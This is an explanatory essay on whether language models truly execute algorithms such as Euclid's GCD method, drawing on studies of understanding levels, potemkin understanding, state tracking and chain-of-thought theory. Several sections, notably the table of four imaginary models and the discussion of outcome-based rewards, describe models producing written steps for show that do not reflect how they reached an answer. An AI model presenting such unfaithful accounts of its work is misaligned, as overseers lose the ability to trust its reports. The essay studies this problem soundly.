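# Do language models understand the algorithms they appear to run? Right answers, execution traces and wrong procedures learned in training

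## What it means to follow an algorithm, and why a right answer does not show it

An algorithm is a definite sequence of steps for working something out, such as long division or a method for sorting a list. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can describe many algorithms, write code for them and often give the answers they produce. But a model can also give such an answer without carrying out the algorithm, by remembering the answer or using another rule that happens to give the same result. Telling these cases apart is hard, and an example from school arithmetic illustrates most of the difficulty.

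Euclid's algorithm, which dates from about 300 BC, finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers: the largest number that divides both without a remainder. Divide the larger number by the smaller and keep the remainder. Then divide the smaller number by that remainder, and go on in the same way until a division leaves nothing over. The last divisor is the answer. Take 462 and 946, a pair from a survey on algorithms that Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, gave to students and to several GPT models. The work takes two lines:

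946 = 2 × 462 + 22

462 = 21 × 22 + 0

So the GCD of 946 and 462 is 22. The method works because any number that divides both 946 and 462 must also divide 946 − 2 × 462, which is 22, and any number that divides both 462 and 22 must divide 946. The pairs (946, 462) and (462, 22) therefore have the same common divisors, and the GCD of the second pair is 22 because 22 divides 462 exactly. Euclid's own version, *Proposition 2* of the seventh book of the *Elements*, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the number left over divides the one before it. Subtracting 462 from 946 twice leaves 22, the same remainder as one division.

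One false rule for finding the GCD is to subtract the smaller number from the larger once and give the result. This is Euclid's method stopped after one subtraction. It correctly gives 8 for 24 and 16, and 5 for 15 and 10, but it gives 9 for 24 and 15, whose GCD is 3. The rule works exactly when the difference between the two numbers divides them both, which is true of 382 of the 4,950 pairs of different numbers from 1 to 100, a little under 8%. A tester who drew pairs at random would catch the error almost at once, but one who used only pairs whose difference divides both numbers, such as 24 and 16, would never catch it.

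### One function, many algorithms

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, however anyone computes it. The greatest common divisor (GCD) is a function that maps (946, 462) to 22. Euclid's algorithm is one way to compute it. Another is to factor both numbers into primes, 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11 and 946 = 2 × 11 × 43, and multiply the primes they share, 2 and 11. Someone who sees only the answer 22 cannot tell which algorithm was used to get it, or whether one was used at all.

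Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr to language models. The scheme separates the problem a system solves from the representations and steps it uses to solve it. A programmer who writes a GCD routine knows its steps because she chose them. Training produces a language model's steps without anyone choosing them, so researchers have to infer them afterwards, as cognitive scientists have long had to do with people.

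A model's errors can help show whether it is following an algorithm. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in ordinary text. A procedure that counted the letters would do about equally well on both. If the testers had used only lists of 30, they would have concluded that GPT-4 could count. Newer models may count perfectly well, but right answers on lists of a single length would still not show that they do.

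Right answers, however many, cannot logically prove which rule is in use. The philosopher Saul Kripke showed this in 1982 with an invented function called quaddition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Quaddition matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both functions equally well. The functions differ only for sums with larger numbers, such as 68 + 57, where addition gives 125 and quaddition gives 5. Kripke's imagined sceptic also argues that no fact about the person, not even the workings of a built-in adding machine, makes it true that they meant addition all along.

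A tester can examine a model without answering that sceptic, by naming a rival rule and choosing an input on which it disagrees with the real algorithm, as "subtract once" does at (24, 15). A correct answer there rules out that rival but leaves any number of others possible, so the choice of rivals matters. A learner could well pick up "subtract once", since it is the first step of the right method and the early examples may all fit it, whereas nobody would pick up quaddition, a philosopher's device, by accident.

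### How a language model produces its text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in the text so far as numbers, passes them through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that has just written "946 = 2 ×" may produce "462" on the next run, and "462" is then part of the input for the run after that. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues against calling such text "thinking", stresses that each run differs from the last only by the one added token.

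The model's fixed number of layers matters for a method like Euclid's, where the number of steps depends on the input. The pair (946, 462) needs two divisions, while the smaller pair (24, 15) needs four. The model can't add layers when an input needs more steps, but it runs through its layers again for every token it writes. This is the main theoretical reason why writing out steps can help.

Text that a model writes before its final answer is called a chain of thought. Despite the name, it may not record how the model arrived at the answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long chain of thought without such prompting because developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning. As Kambhampati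 and colleagues describe the process, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a separate program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely.

An outcome-based reward is a training signal that scores only the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose published training recipe rewarded right answers and proper formatting but did not directly score the content of the steps. Other methods score the steps too. Under a purely outcome-based reward, however, a model that gives 8 as the greatest common divisor of 24 and 16 gets the same reward whether it ran Euclid's algorithm or subtracted once and stopped.

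What a model learns also depends on its training distribution, which is the kinds of examples in its training data and how often each kind appears. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike those examples, for instance because it is longer or has a different structure. If every training pair resembled (24, 16), then (24, 15) would be out of distribution, and the false rule would show only on inputs like that. Outsiders rarely know what went into a commercial model's training data, so they often cannot tell which inputs are new to it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the extreme case, in which the test questions themselves were in the training data and a model can answer them from memory alone. Reid and Vempala's survey is public, so its questions may be in a later model's training data, and that model's right answer on 462 and 946 would be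 weak evidence that it followed the algorithm.

### Four questions about one answer

An execution trace is the record of the states that an algorithm passes through on one input. In Euclid's algorithm, the state is the current pair of numbers, so the trace for the first example is (946, 462), (462, 22), (22, 0). People also use "trace" for the text in which a model presents such a record, which causes confusion because the text may not match what the model did.

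A written trace is valid if the stated algorithm permits every step, including stopping, on the given input. For example, Euclid's algorithm can be used to find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 16. The trace "24 − 16 = 8, so the answer is 8" contains no false arithmetic, and the algorithm permits the subtraction. A checker that examined only the arithmetic would therefore accept the trace, but it is invalid because it stops without establishing that 8 divides 16.

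A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Validity and faithfulness are independent, as four imaginary models show. Each is asked to find the GCD of 24 and 16 by Euclid's algorithm, and each gives the right answer.

| How the model gets 8 | What it writes before the answer | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the divisions as it writes them | 24 = 1 × 16 + 8; 16 = 2 × 8 + 0 | Yes | Yes |
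| Subtracts once, then writes Euclid's lines for show | 24 = 1 × 16 + 8; 16 = 2 × 8 + 0 | Yes | No |
| Subtracts once | 24 − 16 = 8 | No | Yes |
| Remembers the answer | 24 = 1 × 16 + 6; 16 = 2 × 6 + 4 | No | No |

The first two models write exactly the same text, so even a careful reader can't tell the models apart from it, and a perfect step-by-step checker would pass both. Puduppully and colleagues, who built their study around such a checker, say that it measures whether the steps are valid but does not settle whether they are faithful.

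To judge whether a chain of thought is faithful, we need to know what the answer depended on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as influence that runs from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, P influences A directly, without going through C. The framework sets two conditions. Sufficiency means that C determines A, so the prompt adds almost no information about the answer for a reader who already has the chain of thought. Necessity means that the model needed C to reach A. Sufficiency alone is a weak condition, because anyone can read 22 off the two lines for 946 and 462, even if the model had the 22 before it wrote either line. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing the dependence by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

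Even a trace that passes such a test may leave a lot out. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as a state that later computation can use, rather than a log of past computation, and points out that different computations can lead to the same state. For example, the line "946 = 2 × 462 + 22" supplies the 22 that the next line needs, but it does not record how the model got the quotient 2. The model could have estimated it, recalled it or worked it out by some internal arithmetic that has no name. A chain of thought can therefore give the order of the divisions faithfully without showing how the model did each one.

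One response to one problem therefore raises four questions: whether the answer is right, whether the written trace is valid, whether the trace produced the answer, and whether the model understands the algorithm. A yes to the first three does not imply a yes to the fourth. A ten-line program that prints each division as it performs it would pass the first three, but few people would say it knows why the method works or what would go wrong if it stopped early. So Reid and Vempala grade understanding in levels, by what else someone can do with the algorithm besides run it. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because a student who understands Euclid's algorithm can still make a subtraction error. Ku and colleagues apply psychologists' distinction between competence and performance to models for the same reason, since a wrong answer may come from the wording of the question rather than a missing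 ability.

### What researchers disagree about

By 2026 the first question had become much less contentious than the third. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from that year, describes reasoning models that solve famous open problems, including the unit distance problem in geometry, and researchers who disagree about whether the models' written steps show how they solved them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can look at its chain of thought, though OpenAI released only a rewritten summary for the geometry proof. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University accept the results but doubt that the text reliably describes what happens inside the model.

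How much this matters depends partly on whether anyone can check the result by other means, as they often can in mathematics. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Those programs needed only the finished proof, and would have accepted the same file from a person, from a model with a faithful chain of thought or from one whose chain of thought was nonsense.

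## Definitions of understanding, and what questioning models and students found

A program can certify a proof without showing whether the proof's author understood it. Testing whether someone understands an algorithm requires a definition of understanding that they could fail to meet. Reid and Vempala based theirs on a 2013 proposal by the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who held that understanding something means having an internal representation of it that one can manipulate to draw useful inferences. On their definition, a person or a model knows an algorithm if it holds some representation of the algorithm in long-term memory, and understands it to the extent that it can use the representation to answer questions.

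The definition separates the algorithm that the questions are about from the procedure that the person or model runs internally to answer them, which may be different. Someone who teaches Euclid's algorithm well may find the GCD of 24 and 16 by remembering the eight times table, and would still count as understanding Euclid's algorithm.

### Five levels of understanding an algorithm

Reid and Vempala sort their questions into five levels and split the top two into a mathematical form (a) and a verbal form (b). Their questions about Euclid's algorithm are as follows.

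| Level | What it takes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Right answers on simple inputs | Compute GCD(24, 15) |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | The steps as well as the answer | Compute GCD(462, 946) and show each step |
| 3. Representation | Levels 1 and 2, plus code or instructions that work on any input | Write a function that computes the GCD of any two integers |
| 4a. Exemplification | An input that makes the algorithm behave in a stated way | Which x between 0 and 55 makes GCD(55, x) take the most steps, and how did you choose it? |
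| 4b. Explanation | An account fitted to a particular audience | Explain the algorithm to a student who struggles with algebra and remainders |
| 5a. Extrapolation | Working out what a change to the input or the algorithm does | If x > y, does GCD(2x, y) always take more divisions than GCD(x, y)? |
| 5b. Counterfactual reasoning | Explaining such differences in words | Why do consecutive Fibonacci numbers make the algorithm take longest? |

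The lower levels are easy to pass without much understanding. Someone passes level 1 if, for some limits on memory and time, they give the algorithm's output for every input it can process within those limits. A memorised table of small cases would be enough. Level 2 requires the algorithm's steps, but those steps need not have produced the answer, so a valid but unfaithful trace would pass. Reid and Vempala point out that a hard-coded script could reach level 3, and they class that level and everything below it as shallow learning.

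A correct answer to the question about GCD(55, x) is harder to fake. The answer is 34, which requires eight divisions. In the first seven, the smaller number goes into the larger only once: 55 = 34 + 21, 34 = 21 + 13, 21 = 13 + 8, 13 = 8 + 5, 8 = 5 + 3, 5 = 3 + 2 and 3 = 2 + 1. The eighth, 2 = 2 × 1, leaves no remainder.

Working backwards shows why no other x takes as long. Each number in the chain is a multiple of the next one plus the one after that, so it is at least as large as the sum of those two. The last divisor is at least 1 and the number it divides is at least 2, so the numbers before them must be at least 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55. Nine divisions would need a starting number of at least 89. Eight are possible from 55, but only if x is at least 34 and the first remainder is at least 21. Since x and that remainder can't add up to more than 55, x must be 34. These minimum values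 are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, so the same argument can be used to answer the level 5b question.

One counterexample is enough to answer the level 5a question. GCD(24, 15) takes four divisions, but doubling the 24 gives GCD(48, 15), which takes only two (48 = 3 × 15 + 3, then 15 = 5 × 3). A student who thinks bigger numbers mean more work will get this wrong, even if she has computed many GCDs correctly.

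### What the students and the GPT models could do

Reid and Vempala tried the scale on Euclid's algorithm and on the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds the most traffic that a network can carry from one point to another when every link has a limited capacity. Ford-Fulkerson looks for a path with room to spare, called an augmenting path, sends as much along it as will fit, and repeats until no such path is left. The researchers recruited 34 students from algorithms courses and analysed 23 of them, 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students, after dropping those who said they did not understand the algorithm or answered less than half the survey. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each took 30 randomised versions of the survey for each algorithm. Graders marked every answer by hand from 0 to 2. These are the mean scores on Ford-Fulkerson:

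| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Undergraduates | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run it on a trivial network | 1.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2. Run it on a medium network | 0.43 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 3. Complete the code | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 4a. Give an example | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4b. Explain it | 0.76 | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
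| 5a. Give a counterexample | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| 5b. Extend it, in words | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The models wrote code better than they ran the algorithm, and the students did the reverse. GPT-4o had full marks for code on both algorithms but only 1.30 for running Ford-Fulkerson on a medium network. Strictly, it therefore did not reach level 3, which includes the two levels below it. Reid and Vempala suggest that the models' training data included a lot of published code for these algorithms, which seems likely.

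One level 4a question asked for a network on which Ford-Fulkerson finds exactly six augmenting paths. The easy answer is to connect the start to six separate points and each of those to the end. Of nine students who had this question, six gave that answer and three left it blank. None of the models' networks needed six paths, and every one the researchers reviewed was too small to allow more than five. The students knew what parallel paths were and saw that six would do, presumably without running the algorithm in their heads. Reid and Vempala took the failure as a sign that the models couldn't manipulate their representation of the inputs in this way.

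The models also made mistakes that no student made. One question was whether GCD(a, b, c) equals GCD(GCD(a, b), GCD(b, c)), which is true. GPT-3.5 answered that it was false and gave 8, 12 and 6 as a counterexample, although both sides equal 2. GPT-4 identified its failed counterexamples but kept producing new ones, in some cases until the text stopped making sense.

The model scores are out of date, since the newest of the three models is from May 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The student averages are also unreliable, because the 23 students were split among six versions of the survey, an average of fewer than four per version. GPT-4 outscored the undergraduates on the last three questions, but Reid and Vempala declined to conclude that it understood the algorithms better, partly because the students may have been tired.

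### Similar questions for newer models

For *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had competitive programmers write over 3,000 new problems, each needing exactly one of 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model, solved 92% of the problems that need only simple methods such as brute-force search, but 49% of those that need dynamic programming and related methods, which build the answer to a large problem from stored answers to smaller, overlapping ones. Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards solved problems and never teaches when dynamic programming applies. That may be right, but the scores would look much the same if the dynamic programming problems were just harder. The test also stays at level 1, because it counts only final answers.

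*TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to level 5. It gives models the complete rules of a small machine whose current state and input determine its next state and output. Models must run the machine forward in one task and identify which inputs were necessary for an output in the other. In the paper's example, a bot handles proposed code changes. On day one, the tests pass, a reviewer approves and the bot sends the change to review, which it would not have done without both. On day two, the tests fail and nobody approves, but neither affects what the bot does, because only one route leads out of review.

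DeepSeek-R1 got 96% of the steps right when it ran the machines forward and 32% when it had to pick out the necessary inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 83% of forward steps right, and 33% on the necessary-input task at steps where some input did matter. In over 94% of their causal errors, the models listed inputs that were not needed. Holzer and colleagues conclude that models simulate without understanding causes. But finding the necessary inputs takes more work than a single run, because it means rerunning the machine with different inputs and comparing the results, so anyone could be expected to do somewhat worse at it. Holzer and colleagues also found that small models closed much of the gap after training on such problems. The gap may therefore come largely from what the models had practised, although a person who could run a process but not say which inputs mattered would seem not to understand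 it.

### Explaining a rule without being able to apply it

Some models state a rule correctly but break it when they apply it, which is a problem for anyone who judges understanding by explanations. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9 and gave their difference as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model correctly described lining up the points and reading the digits from the left, and worked through the same pair as its example.

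Zhang attributes the failure to a "split-brain" in which models store instructions and calculations separately. As evidence, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms (an instruction, a bare equation and a word problem) and mapped how LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, represented them internally. The instructions clustered separately from the other two forms. This is weak evidence, because texts worded so differently would probably cluster apart even in a model that used the instructions to do its arithmetic. Zhang also argues that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve, but complexity theorists showed decades ago that it lies inside. The analysis also covers only models working without tools or written reasoning steps. A model that does write steps can carry out explicit rules well, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it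 scored 96% on Holzer and colleagues' machines.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a general account of why a correct explanation can mislead a tester. Kripke's quaddition example showed that no finite list of right answers can settle which rule someone is using. Yet teachers find out with only a few questions whether students understand the GCD.

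Mancoridis and colleagues explain this by the limited ways in which people go wrong. They write f\* for the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h for the set of interpretations that people hold, right and wrong. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that agrees with f\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. Nobody interprets addition as quaddition, so an exam needn't rule it out. But a model's interpretations may come from a different set, F_l. If F_l contains rules that no person would hold, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

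The paper tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a definition of each concept as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples, on a scale where random guessing scores 1, so the models were wrong in about 28% of cases. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

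*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't use, so stating a definition is poor evidence of understanding even in people. It also objects that the study had no human comparison and that the scaling inflates the numbers. The first two objections are fair, but the third goes too far, because the critique halves all three failure rates when the paper's caption says that only the recognition scores were doubled. Its author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated the concern about definitions, and found that models that also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on ten further questions.

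*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea to newer models and to rules that behave more like algorithms. It used 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies it to a new grid. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a valid pair, repair a broken one, and work back from an output to a possible input. Five models, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles. They passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a set of 50 newly written ones.

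Part of this drop is due to unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. On 20 puzzles that it had passed, asking five different kinds of question exposed a failure only slightly more often than asking one kind of question five times (25.5% of trials against 20.2%).

Beger and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the programs that the same models had written. Where the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here because a wrong answer will almost always conflict with a correct program, so the figure doesn't mean that models contradict themselves four times out of five. It does show that most of these errors did not come from misreading the rule and then applying the misreading consistently. The models answered each question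 in a fresh session, mostly at low reasoning effort, and could not see their own program. A person in that position might make such mistakes too, but the study, like the one it builds on, did not test people on all the tasks.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports the same pattern in more practical work. Strong models in the study could state a constraint correctly but failed to keep to it throughout a long calculation. They also used a familiar formula unchanged when a condition in the problem ruled it out.

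### Does it matter how the answer came about?

Reid and Vempala define understanding by what someone can do with an algorithm, whatever goes on inside them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to refute views of this kind. Its programmers write down every possible conversation up to a fixed length, such as an hour, in which one side talks sensibly, and the machine looks up its next line. It would pass any typed test of that length, including tests of all five levels, yet Block held that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence its answers showed belonged to the programmers.

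Nobody could build Block's machine because its table would be too large, and for algorithms the size is easy to calculate. A table of the GCD of every pair of numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, but a table for every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹. So a model that reliably gets random ten-digit pairs right must be computing something. Reid and Vempala make a similar point about their randomised questions, which the models had almost certainly never seen. But this only rules out tables. The model could be running Euclid's algorithm, factoring both numbers, or combining several tricks, and anyone who defines understanding by performance has to say that it doesn't matter which.

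A second view is that understanding an algorithm means running the right process. Melanie Mitchell's remark to Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust the system, suggests this view. John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is a problem for it. Searle imagined a person who reads no Chinese and answers Chinese questions by following an English rulebook that matches symbols to other symbols. The answers look fluent from outside, but Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

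Searle's Chinese room can be adapted to Euclid's algorithm with little change. Suppose a clerk has a rulebook for long division, written in symbols she doesn't recognise as digits, with instructions to keep dividing until a certain symbol appears. She runs the algorithm perfectly and her written trace is both valid and faithful, but she has no idea that she is finding a common divisor. A standard reply to Searle is that the whole system, clerk and rulebook together, understands. Here one can test that reply by asking the room why it stops when it does. If the rulebook covers only division, the system can't answer. If it also covers such questions, and the answers are good, the question is again whether good answers are enough for understanding.

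Running the right process isn't necessary every time either, as the teacher who remembers the eight times table shows. But knowing which process a model runs helps predict its mistakes. Someone who knows that a model subtracts once and stops can predict that it will fail on 24 and 15, however good its past scores. Process therefore matters even to people who have no interest in the word "understanding". Tal Linzen of New York University and Google described a similar practical aim to Quanta, that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

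A third position is that understanding comes in degrees. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a claim of this sort about reasoning models. It holds that their simulated reasoning is among the things people do when they reason, though the models don't meet richer accounts of reasoning.

The evidence fits degrees of understanding better than a yes or no, but it doesn't fit a single scale. GPT-4o was better than the undergraduates at writing code for Ford-Fulkerson but worse at running the algorithm. In Beger and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 24 points on ordinary puzzles but matched it on passing all five of the other tasks. Listing what a model can do with an algorithm is therefore more informative than ranking the model.

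### People take shortcuts too

A common reply to this evidence is that people would fail many of the same tests. People use shortcuts too. The students who thought of six parallel paths did so without running Ford-Fulkerson, and their shortcut was a sign of understanding. Unlike "subtract once", it works for a reason the students could probably have given.

People also misdescribe how they reach their conclusions. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. So the fact that some models misreport how they do arithmetic doesn't, on its own, show that they understand less than people do.

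The reply is effective against anyone who holds models to a standard that people don't meet, but it gives less reason to trust a model's exam results. Teachers have had centuries to learn which mistakes students make with fractions or long division, and they write their questions to catch those mistakes. Nobody has a comparable list of the mistakes language models make, and a list made for one model may not apply to the next.

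## What writing out the steps changes: theory and prompting experiments

Questioning a model can't settle which procedure it runs, but the design of language models rules out some procedures. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares one pass through a model's layers to a circuit that gets wider, but not deeper, as the input gets longer.

A model that follows Euclid's algorithm but gives the GCD without writing out the steps has to do every division in one forward pass, and with large enough numbers it will run out of layers. If it writes down each remainder, it can start the next division in a new pass.

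Few layers don't always mean few steps, however. Some procedures that look sequential have a parallel equivalent that gives exactly the same answers.

### Eight swaps, one at a time and in pairs

Five cups stand upside down in positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 1. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 2 and 5, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and finally 3 and 4. Following the ball gives these positions:

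1 → 2 → 3 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 1 → 3 → 4

The ball ends at position 4. This takes eight steps, and each one needs the result of the last.

Another way is to work out what pairs of swaps do together, before knowing where the ball is. The first swap moves the cup at position 1 to position 2, and the second moves it on to position 3. Repeating this for the other four starting positions gives the first row of the table below. The first four rows don't depend on one another, so four people could fill them in at the same time.

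| Round | Swaps combined | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 and 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The second round combines the results of the first. Swaps 1 and 2 move a cup from position 1 to 3, and swaps 3 and 4 move a cup from position 3 to 5, so the first four swaps move a cup from position 1 to 5. The last row gives the final position of every cup, and the ball is again at 4.

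Combining the swaps in pairs takes more work in total, because it tracks all five cups, but it needs three rounds instead of eight steps. Each further round doubles the number of swaps the method can handle, so 20 rounds are enough for a million. Researchers have long tried and failed to shorten Euclid's algorithm in this way.

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that the pairing method works for every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input. The five cups are an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement. For any automaton and any number of inputs T, some transformer (the type of network behind most language models) computes every state exactly with O(log T) layers, meaning at most a constant multiple of log T.

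Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer can tell whether a light is on after T presses of a switch by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. Tracking four cups also takes only a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. No fixed number is enough for five cups unless TC⁰, the fixed-depth class that includes multiplication, equals a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists doubt. NC¹ allows only simpler gates, but its depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The five-cup result assumes that the network's size grows at most polynomially with T and that its numbers have O(log T) bits. It also concerns sequences that grow without limit, so it doesn't prevent a model with a dozen layers from tracking eight swaps, or a hundred.

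Liu and colleagues call all these methods shortcuts, which is confusing because the word more often means a rule that works only on familiar inputs. The pairing method works on every input, so a model that used it would be running a correct algorithm, though not the one most people would use. But if the model then wrote "1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 2, 1, 3, 4" as its working, the trace would be valid but unfaithful.

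### Which method trained models learn

Training may not find a network that can do a task, even when a proof shows that one exists. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best run got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because they saw at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

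The models did much worse on unfamiliar sequences. On the light-switch task, accuracy fell when presses were more or less common than in training, and the errors came at totals the models had seldom seen. This fits a model that counts the presses and then recalls whether the total is odd or even. That method is exact, but the models had apparently learned the answers for only some totals, and a test at the usual totals would have missed the gap. When Liu and colleagues instead trained a transformer to write down the state after every input, and to favour recent tokens, its accuracy stayed perfect on longer sequences and unusual totals.

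Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for signs of a model's method in its internal activations. They trained several models, mostly the small Pythia-160M, to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 reshufflings, without writing intermediate steps. Then they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the current arrangement from the activations at each layer. The longest sequence for which a probe could do this would grow by one with each layer if the model handled one reshuffling per layer, and would double with each layer if the model combined them in pairs.

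It roughly doubled. The researchers also replaced some activations with ones from a different sequence to see which ones the answer depended on, and the results were again consistent with pairing. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation in any model.

Some of the models first worked out whether the reshufflings amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then used pairing to find the right one among the rest. These models tended to do worse on long sequences, where they still got odd or even right after they had begun to get the arrangement wrong. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could end up with different methods. Li, Guo and Andreas could push a model towards the odd-or-even method by first training it to predict whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

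The researchers caution that a model using one of the algorithms must show the patterns they looked for, but that showing those patterns doesn't prove it uses the algorithm. The models were also small and trained on an artificial task. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), the team says that size made little difference and that larger models would probably behave similarly, but they did not test how a chatbot keeps track of a story or a program.

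### Written tokens as memory

A model that writes the ball's position after every swap only ever has to work out one swap at a time. The text serves as its memory. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds by comparing transformers with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape one cell at a time and can run any algorithm. Their main result is

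TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

Here n is the length of the input and t(n) is the number of tokens the model may write before answering. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with that many tokens. The left side means that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in about t(n) steps, a transformer can solve it with about t(n) written tokens. The right side means that the transformer can't solve anything that would need a Turing machine to use more than about t(n) + log n cells of tape. What a model can do therefore depends on how much it writes:

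| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need about log n cells of memory |
| About n | Every finite automaton, including the five cups, but nothing that needs more than about n cells |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

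The limits hold for transformers whose numerical precision, in bits, grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results need further idealisations. Each attention head, the part of a layer that looks back at earlier tokens, must give equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others. It can't look at its own position, and the layers must be able to normalise a chosen part of their input instead of all of it. Standard models differ from this in small ways, so strictly speaking, the positive results apply to a close variant of them.

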